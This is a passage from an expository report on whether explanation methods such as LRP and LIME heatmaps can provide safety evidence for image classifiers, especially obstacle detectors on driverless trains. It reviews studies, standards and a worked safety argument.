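2. Use LRP to compute the relevance of every neuron in the network's internal layers for each of these images.
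3. In each layer, measure the distance between every pair of heatmaps and merge similar images into clusters. Keep the layer with the tightest clusters.
4. Have engineers look at a few images from each cluster and identify the likely cause of the errors.
5. From a pool of new, unlabelled images, select those whose heatmaps are closest to the clusters, and label only those.
6. Duplicate images where necessary so that every cluster has equal weight, then retrain the network.

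One of the networks sorts a driver's gaze into eight directions. Some clusters contained eyes with the pupil barely visible, and others contained gaze angles close to the boundary between two directions. Another contained eyes looking straight ahead, for which the developers had not defined a class. Retraining would not fix the missing class, and counting errors would not have revealed it.

Fahmy and colleagues checked the causes using simulated images, for which the simulator records settings such as the angle of the head. They listed values likely to cause trouble, such as a head turned fully to one side, and tested whether the images in each cluster were concentrated near one of these values. This was true of 13 of 15 clusters for gaze direction, 15 of 17 for head pose and 8 of 14 for closed eyes. The check doesn't require the heatmaps to be faithful, which is valuable because the LRP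 rule they describe uses only positive weights, and Sixt and colleagues found that such rules lose information from the later layers.

The retraining results, averaged over ten runs, were less impressive than they first appear. The last column gives the better of two alternatives that chose new images at random, with the same number of images to label:

| Task | Errors | Clusters | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After best alternative |
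|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |

Most of the improvement came from more training data. Selecting the images by heatmap added between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points. Even that may be an overestimate, because Fahmy and colleagues measured the final accuracy on the same test images whose errors had guided the selection. A developer who retrains the train's detector in this way needs fresh test images to calculate the new upper confidence limit.

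The saving in human effort is larger. At five images per cluster, an engineer would look at 80 of the 5,371 gaze errors. If the train's detector missed 4% of 367,702 test images, there would be about 14,700 misses, and with 20 clusters an engineer would review 100 of them. Fahmy and colleagues did not test whether engineers find the causes faster, and left that to later work.

This kind of analysis does not require LRP. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) describes SAFE, a later method from the same group. SAFE clusters misclassified images by features that a separate, pre-trained network extracts, so it does not need access to the tested network's internals. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) evaluates 99 configurations of the two methods.

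Clustering the errors cannot reveal a shortcut that gives the right answer on every test image, because there are no errors to cluster. The cone detector would pass such an analysis. To catch the shortcut, the developer would have to examine heatmaps of correct answers, as SpRAy does.

### What clean heatmaps leave open

If a heatmap marks a cone, and editing the cone makes the detector miss the obstacle, that defeats the claim that the train's detector recognises obstacles by their own appearance. A heatmap that marks the obstacle supports the claim only for that image, and the padding shortcut shows that even a set of clean-looking heatmaps can prove little.

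If the detector relies on a shortcut in one image in 500, a random sample of 500 heatmaps has a 37% chance of including none of those images. If reviewers find no sign of the shortcut in 500 heatmaps, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that it affects fewer than about 1.4% of images. If they would notice the shortcut in only half of the heatmaps that show it, this upper bound doubles to about 2.7%.

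Like an error count, these figures apply only to conditions the sample covers. They also hold only if the heatmap would show the shortcut, which is doubtful for a cue such as overall brightness.

### Searching for a shortcut nobody has named

Finding the PASCAL VOC tag was a success, but one success does not show how often a search fails. To measure this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Before training, they gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

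To confirm that a network had learned the cue, the researchers added the cue to images of other classes. They counted the network as contaminated if its answer switched to the cue's class in more than 85% of cases, and as clean if it switched in fewer than 10%. They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network, using four gradient-based attribution methods but neither LRP nor LIME.

These are the structural similarity values for the tag in the hand X-rays:

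| Heatmaps compared | Guided backpropagation | Other three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated network on a tagged image, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.81 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Contaminated and clean networks on an untagged image | 0.75 | 0.35–0.39 |
| Clean network on a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.61 | 0.46–0.56 |

When the tag was in the image, the heatmaps of contaminated networks marked it fairly well. But the heatmaps of clean networks also tended to mark the tag, although those networks did not use it (last row). An assessor who relied on such a heatmap could reject a sound detector, so a suspicious heatmap needs an editing test before it counts against the developer.

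The middle row represents an engineer who does not know about the tag and happens to look at untagged images. With guided backpropagation, the contaminated network looks much like the clean one. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the other methods' heatmaps did differ between the two networks. But an engineer normally has no clean network for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

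Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for the contaminated classifier was 4. With heatmaps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group with a median of 2 had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a classifier depends on a concept the user specifies.

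Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, 2022) replied that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. They tested whether a computer could find the shortcut where people fail. For each cue, they trained 100 contaminated and 100 clean networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from, which guessing would get right half the time.

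Given heatmaps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square in the corner, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise spread over the whole picture. For images of the contaminated class without the shortcut, it was right 84% to 90% of the time. Heatmaps can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut even when the shortcut is absent from the image, although Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot see that evidence. Lists of the training images that most influenced an answer gave higher overall accuracy, at 80% to 89%.

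The reply weakens the claim that explanations contain no useful information about unknown shortcuts, but it doesn't give a railway developer a practical detector. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had deliberately trained with or without the same cue, and anyone who can build such a set already knows which cue to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues advise starting from a suspected cue, choosing images that contain it, and computing heatmaps for the class it goes with. For the train, suspected cues might include cones, timestamps and the high-visibility clothing of railway staff. But once testers suspect a cue, they can test it more directly by inserting or removing it and counting the misses. Heatmaps are most useful for suggesting cues that nobody had thought of, as they did with the source tag and the padding. The planted-shortcut experiments give little reason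 to expect this every time.

### How people read explanations

All these methods end with a person looking at pictures and drawing a conclusion. According to TU Dresden's *New project* (2023), the XRAISE project investigates how explainable AI could improve safety evaluations of railway systems, with funding from Germany's Federal Railway Authority from 2024 to 2026. The project appears not to have published a final report by early December 2026, but several of its studies are available.

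*How explainable AI affects human performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which include LRP and LIME heatmaps. None of the project's railway experiments used LRP or LIME. They all simulated the AI system so that the researchers could control its mistakes and explanations exactly.

*How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, 33 participants watched 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks, mostly from the collection by Tagiew and colleagues. The researchers had drawn red ellipses by hand to mark the people that the system had supposedly detected. Participants rated how well the system had done its job. The instructions explained that its only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. Yet across the three experiments, where people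 stood relative to the tracks influenced the ratings most.

The participants' concern was sensible, because missing a person on the track matters more than missing one on a platform. Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, found that train drivers do far more than identify objects when judging collision risk. But an assessor who doesn't separate how well a detector finds people from how dangerous its misses are may give it a good mark because its misses happened to be harmless in the test.

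The next experiment used concept-based explanations. Such an explanation shows other images that activate the network in a similar way, and the viewer has to work out what they have in common. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 participants to rate a simulated system that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. Each explanation consisted of five hand-picked image snippets. If the scene showed a person walking on the tracks, the snippets might show other people walking on the tracks, people doing various things on the tracks, or people who merely wore similar clothes. These are the mean ratings out of 100; the last two columns cover scenes that the system had called dangerous:

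| What the snippets had in common with the scene | All scenes | Participant agreed with "dangerous" | Participant disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action, same relation to the tracks | 62.8 | 90.8 | 40.7 |
| Various actions, same relation | 54.8 | 78.5 | 38.5 |
| One wrong action, same relation | 56.6 | 81.3 | 37.4 |
| Same action, various relations | 39.9 | 65.9 | 21.7 |
| Only a surface feature such as clothing | 31.9 | 44.3 | 18.3 |

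Participants noticed when the explanation ignored the tracks. They did not distinguish between a system that generalised over actions, which may be desirable, and one that consistently got the action wrong. Their scores also depended heavily on whether they agreed with the answer. A system that gave an answer the participant considered right, apparently because of someone's clothing, scored slightly higher than one that gave a wrong answer with a perfectly matching explanation. This was not a mistake, because the instructions let participants weigh the answer and the explanation as they liked, but it suggests that a correct answer can make reviewers lenient about a bad reason.

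Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested reliance on an irrelevant background directly. Their 59 participants each rated 128 decisions by a simulated system, again with five explanatory images per decision. If all five repeated the background of the classified scene, this implied that the system had used the background. If the backgrounds varied, it had not. The researchers varied three relevant features in the same way:

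| Feature | Mean rating when repeated | Mean rating when varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants should have given lower ratings when the background repeated, but they gave slightly higher ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Opposing preferences can cancel out in an average, so Müller and Klausing also looked at individuals. For 40 of the 59 participants, the background changed the rating by less than five points, while 14 preferred the repeated background and only 5 preferred the varied one. When the explanatory images disagreed about the person's distance from the tracks, participants on average preferred the repeated background, in effect rewarding a shortcut.

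An instruction video had warned participants that explanatory images that are too similar raise doubts about whether the system will cope with other scenes. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have ignored the background and answered an easier question, whether the features they saw were relevant to danger. They add that real shortcuts would be harder to spot than an exact repetition. For example, all the explanatory images might come from sunny days.

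The participants were novices, mostly from a university's volunteer pool, and railway assessors may do better. Reviewing heatmaps is also a different task, since a bright patch on a source tag is easier to notice than a pattern across five photographs. A developer can measure how often a particular review team notices a shortcut by mixing in heatmaps from a copy of the detector with a planted shortcut. If the reviewers catch 60% of those, 500 clean heatmaps put the upper bound for a similar shortcut at about 2.3% of images, instead of the 1.4% that would apply if they caught them all.

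## What standards, assessors and researchers accept as evidence

No railway standard requires a developer to explain an image classifier's outputs or sets a score that an explanation must reach. The European standards EN 50126 and EN 50129 cover hazard analysis and the demonstration of safety, and EN 50716 covers software. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) finds that only EN 50716 discusses AI, in an annex that describes the challenges in general terms. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé et al., 2026), a paper by employees of the train manufacturer Alstom, concludes that laws and standards still give no clear guidelines for AI in safety-critical railway functions. It also reports that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

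### Rules outside the railway standards

ANSI/UL 4600 gives explanations an indirect role. An assessor needs some way to find out why a system gave a correct answer in order to apply the standard's rule about correct answers reached for the wrong reason. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the standard sets no quantitative requirements tied to safety integrity levels, so a developer has to take the tolerable hazard rate from elsewhere.

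The car industry standard ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a detector that never learned to recognise a fallen branch. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) cites the standard's pass/fail criteria for interpretability, which is how well people can understand a model. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, describes how to build a safety argument for AI in road vehicles, but Zeller and Schnitzer note that it does not specify safety requirements the AI must meet.

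In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides the people who need explanations into two groups. Those who examine a system before or after it operates, such as engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, need to understand how the model behaves. Those who use it in operation, such as pilots, need timely information about its outputs. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that ED-324, the aviation industry's own process standard for AI, missed its planned publication date of late 2024.

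The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues argue that many railway systems fall into the high-risk category and therefore need explainable AI to comply. As adopted in 2024, however, the Act does not apply most of its high-risk requirements directly to AI in products covered by the EU's rail interoperability directive, such as trains. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components under the directive.

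| Document | Does it require explanations? | For whom? | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50126, EN 50129, EN 50716 | No | – | Hazard rates for safety functions, none for explanations |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | Indirectly, through the rule on wrong reasons | Assessors | None tied to integrity levels |
| ISO 21448 | It has criteria for interpretability | Developers and assessors | Developers set their own acceptance criteria |
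| ISO/PAS 8800 | It sets no fixed requirements for the AI | – | None |
| EASA concept paper | Yes, as guidance | Engineers, authorities, investigators and, separately, users | None for explanations |
| EU AI Act | It requires outputs that can be interpreted | Deployers | None; accuracy must be "appropriate" |

A developer could satisfy the AI Act's transparency requirement and still not know how often the detector misses obstacles. A manual that explains what the detector's signals mean and in which conditions it performs badly may help the railway operator more than a heatmap of each image.

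### Explainability in the safe.trAIn project

The German project safe.trAIn built an example safety case for a driverless regional train. Explainability plays a small part in the case, which relies on other evidence to show that the risk is acceptable. European rules let a railway developer show this by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly.

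Thomas and Conrad see little prospect of relying on a code of practice or a comparison with an existing system for obstacle detection. No code of practice covers it, and driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run on protected track. A human driver is another possible comparison, but drivers' performance is hard to quantify. One analysis that Thomas and Conrad cite found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. The remaining option is an explicit risk estimate, for which the developer needs error rates and the frequency of obstacles.

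For this estimate, safe.trAIn considers it appropriate to target a 1% chance that the function fails when the train needs it. Testers could demonstrate this with 99.9% confidence if the function missed none of 688 independent obstacles. The target is much less strict than the freight train's if both trains meet obstacles equally often. If the train needed the function twice a day, the figure in the Bremen risk calculation, a 1% failure rate would mean a missed obstacle about every 50 days, more than 8,000 times the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The two targets would match only if the train needed the function about once in 11 years of continuous running. Data on how often trains meet obstacles could therefore change the required performance by a factor of thousands.

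The project's safety argument starts from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", which are properties of AI that may make a system less safe. The developer breaks each concern down into goals for the particular train, and then into pass-or-fail requirements. Zeller and Schnitzer assign one concern, "lack of explainability", to the stage where developers train and verify the model. They propose to address it with "explainability evaluations", for which they refer to a 2021 review of interpretability methods. They do not specify a method, a pass mark or a test of faithfulness for the obstacle detector, so an assessor could not yet tell from this part of the argument whether a given set of heatmaps was good enough.

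The project did not address "uncertainty concerns", which is a separate entry on the list. safe.trAIn also could not show that it had dealt with unreliability in rare situations or with differences between simulated and real images. A developer could therefore complete the entry on explainability while the entries most closely related to the error rate remained unresolved. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also lists "probabilistic assessment" and "explainability" separately among its seven main challenges for certification.

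The project's most specific use of an explanation technique is to check simulated test data. Real pictures of railway accidents are scarce, so developers also use simulated ones, and an assessor may doubt that a network treats the two alike. Schnitzer and colleagues propose recording which neurons respond to real images and which to simulated ones, then measuring the difference between the two distributions. They consider the simulated images questionable if the difference exceeds a threshold set in advance, and they also require the network to perform similarly on both kinds of image.

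This technique examines neuron activity and does not produce a heatmap, but it shows how information about a network's internal workings can have a clear purpose in a safety case. A pass would support using simulated images in an error estimate. Experts still have to set the threshold by judgement, because nobody knows how large a difference in neuron activity must be before it affects the miss rate.

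Explanations might also help with traceability. Conventional safety standards require developers to trace each requirement to the part of the software that implements it. A neural network has no such parts that a person can read, and the usual check that tests have run all the code is useless, because processing a single random image can run most of a network's code. Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small pieces, specifying the required behaviour for each, and using explanation methods to identify the parts of the network that contribute to that behaviour.

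LRP could attempt this because, unlike LIME, it assigns relevance to hidden neurons. However, high relevance in some neurons when the detector finds a person in the rain does not establish that it will find the next one. Thomas and Conrad claim only a partial solution to the traceability problem. They would also test the network separately on each small piece of the domain to get the error counts.

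### Why researchers disagree about certification

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI, explanation methods and certification. They concluded that explanations can help developers find biases and failures, but expected them to have limited value for certification, which relies on comprehensive and correct information about a system. The interviewees were divided, and one worry was that nobody checks whether the evidence is correct.

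The distinction between development and certification is convincing. Heatmaps that reveal one shortcut help an engineer even if they miss ten others, but a certifier has to worry about those ten. Fifteen interviews are enough to bring out such arguments, though not to establish how many assessors share them.

Supporters of explanations reply that error rates are incomplete evidence too. Lapuschkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that test results are often not enough to judge a classifier's reliability, especially in safety-critical uses, and the source tag in the horse photographs supports this. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, go further and propose explanation as a route to formal certification. They compare it to inspecting a structure, which can show why the structure holds up as well as whether it has held up so far. They argue that a model that relies on the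 right mechanisms is more likely to work in untested conditions.

They propose that assessors compare explanations with known physical laws, use the stability of explanations to look for failures under unusual conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. The comparison with physical laws suits their engineering examples, such as airflow, where assessors can check a model's reasoning against conservation laws. But no such law defines an obstacle on a railway track. The best available substitute might be a list of things that should not affect the classification, such as the colour of the sky.

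The other two parts depend on whether unstable or inconsistent explanations accompany errors. Tests of simulated self-driving cars give some support for this, since heatmaps predicted many failures, but direct measures of the network's uncertainty predicted more. Vinuesa and colleagues offer a perspective and report no experiment on certification. They warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding and need rigorous validation, and they would keep performance tests alongside them. Their position is therefore closer to that of Fresz and colleagues than the phrase "trust by understanding" suggests.

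*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes a way to add explanations to the documents that England's National Health Service already requires for clinical software. These documents include a clinical safety case and a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what the developer has done about it. Gigiu, an independent researcher, calls explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive", to be used alongside tests of performance, bias and safety, but also describes them in the same paper as core safety evidence.

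A simulated warning system for sepsis illustrates the proposal. The attribution method SHAP indicated that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The developer recorded a new hazard, that the system might miss unusual cases, and retrained the model with additional data. A second analysis showed that the weights were better balanced, and LIME explanations of individual predictions agreed with medical expectations.

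An explanation is a sensible basis for opening the hazard log entry, because a suspicion is enough to justify an entry. Closing it requires more evidence, and the example doesn't include a count of missed sepsis cases before and after retraining. A model can weigh the expected measurements and still miss patients with sepsis. For the freight train, a heatmap that marked a shadow could also justify opening an entry, and a test on obstacles without shadows could close it.

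Lefebvre Renard and colleagues object to the explanations themselves, because a method applied to a finished network produces a representation of the model's reasoning that may differ from the real reasoning. They conclude that the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation at present is to use a model people can understand directly, such as a linear regression or a decision tree. Railways have precedents, including an expert system described in 1991 for interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting train routes.

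The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this position in 2019. She argued that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be identical to the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the user does not know which. Rudin also disputes that understandable models must be less accurate.

That case is strongest for tables of data, where each input has a meaning. A decision tree that works on the brightness of individual pixels would be neither accurate nor easy to understand. Rudin and others have developed image networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples. This makes more of the decision visible, but the comparison still depends on features that a neural network has learned.

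A detector needs an error rate even if its workings are fully transparent. Suppose it signals an obstacle whenever at least 50 dark pixels lie between the rails. Anyone can understand that rule and predict the detector's output for any image. But to find out how often it misses obstacles, testers still need to know how often obstacles on the line are pale, small or partly hidden.

Researchers who verify neural networks mathematically have a different complaint about LIME, which is that it lacks guarantees. Fel (2023), in *Don't Lie to Me*, points out that LIME can try only a tiny share of the possible combinations of hidden and visible segments, so it may miss an important one. Marques-Silva objects that LIME does not guarantee that the features it identifies are sufficient for the classifier's answer.

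Neither objection is about probability. No verification researcher appears to have rejected LRP or LIME in print on the grounds that they give no usable probability of correct classification. Trying every combination of segments would answer Fel's objection but would not provide that probability.

### A small safety argument

Ward and Habli published an assurance pattern for interpretability in 2020. An assurance pattern is a reusable outline for a safety argument, and theirs requires the developer to justify the explanation method and its format for a particular time, setting and audience. A heatmap that helps an engineer check whether a classifier relies on shortcuts before approval would need a different justification from one that helps an investigator after a collision.

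*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and classified their claims, arguments and evidence. It places attribution in a family called mechanistic evidence, which covers anything that explains a model's behaviour from its workings. Only six of the works it classified explicitly used mechanistic evidence, the fewest for any family, while about forty used test results. The review covers many kinds of AI, so the counts may differ for image classifiers. It also found that safety cases often do not define what result would be acceptable.

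The following argument therefore covers a single camera channel of the freight train and starts from a tolerable miss rate of about 10%. The train's design can tolerate that rate in each channel only if the channels fail independently, which the developer would have to support in a separate argument.

Claim: on the lines where the train may run, the channel misses at most 10% of obstacles.

- Sub-claim 1: the channel rarely misses obstacles in tests. Evidence: it missed 12 of 300 independent obstacle images, which gives an exact upper confidence limit of 8.8% at 99.9% confidence.
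- Sub-claim 2: the test images represent the lines. Evidence: a comparison of the test set with records of weather, light and obstacles on those lines.
- Sub-claim 3: the channel does not depend on cues that are common in the test images but rare on the lines. Evidence: a review of heatmaps to find possible cues, tests that edit each cue out, and a trial of the reviewers with a planted cue.
- Sub-claim 4: conditions stay within the tested range. Evidence: monitoring of the camera images while the train is in service.

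Heatmaps belong under sub-claim 3. Suppose that many of the people in the test images are railway staff in high-visibility vests, and that the heatmaps often mark the vests. This finding also casts doubt on sub-claim 2, since most people who stray onto a track do not wear such vests. Testers recolour the vests to look like ordinary clothing, and the channel misses nine more people, bringing the total to 21 of the 300 obstacles. The upper limit rises to about 13%, and the claim fails. If recolouring had caused no further misses, the estimate of 8.8% would stand.

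Heatmaps are harder to use as positive evidence for sub-claim 3. Suppose reviewers examine heatmaps of 500 randomly chosen obstacle images that the channel classified correctly, and find no suspicious cue. If they caught 60% of the planted cues in their trial, a similar cue could still affect up to 2.3% of such images, as calculated in the previous section. In the worst case, the channel would miss all of those obstacles if the cue were absent. A cautious assessor would add the 2.3% to the 8.8%, giving 11.1%, and the claim would fail even though the reviewers found no suspicious cue.

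If a review of 2,000 heatmaps found no cue, the addition would fall to about 0.6% and the total to 9.4%, which is low enough. The developer would also have to submit the LRP rules or LIME settings and show that the heatmaps reliably reveal the planted cue. The calculation would still cover only cues that resemble the planted one.
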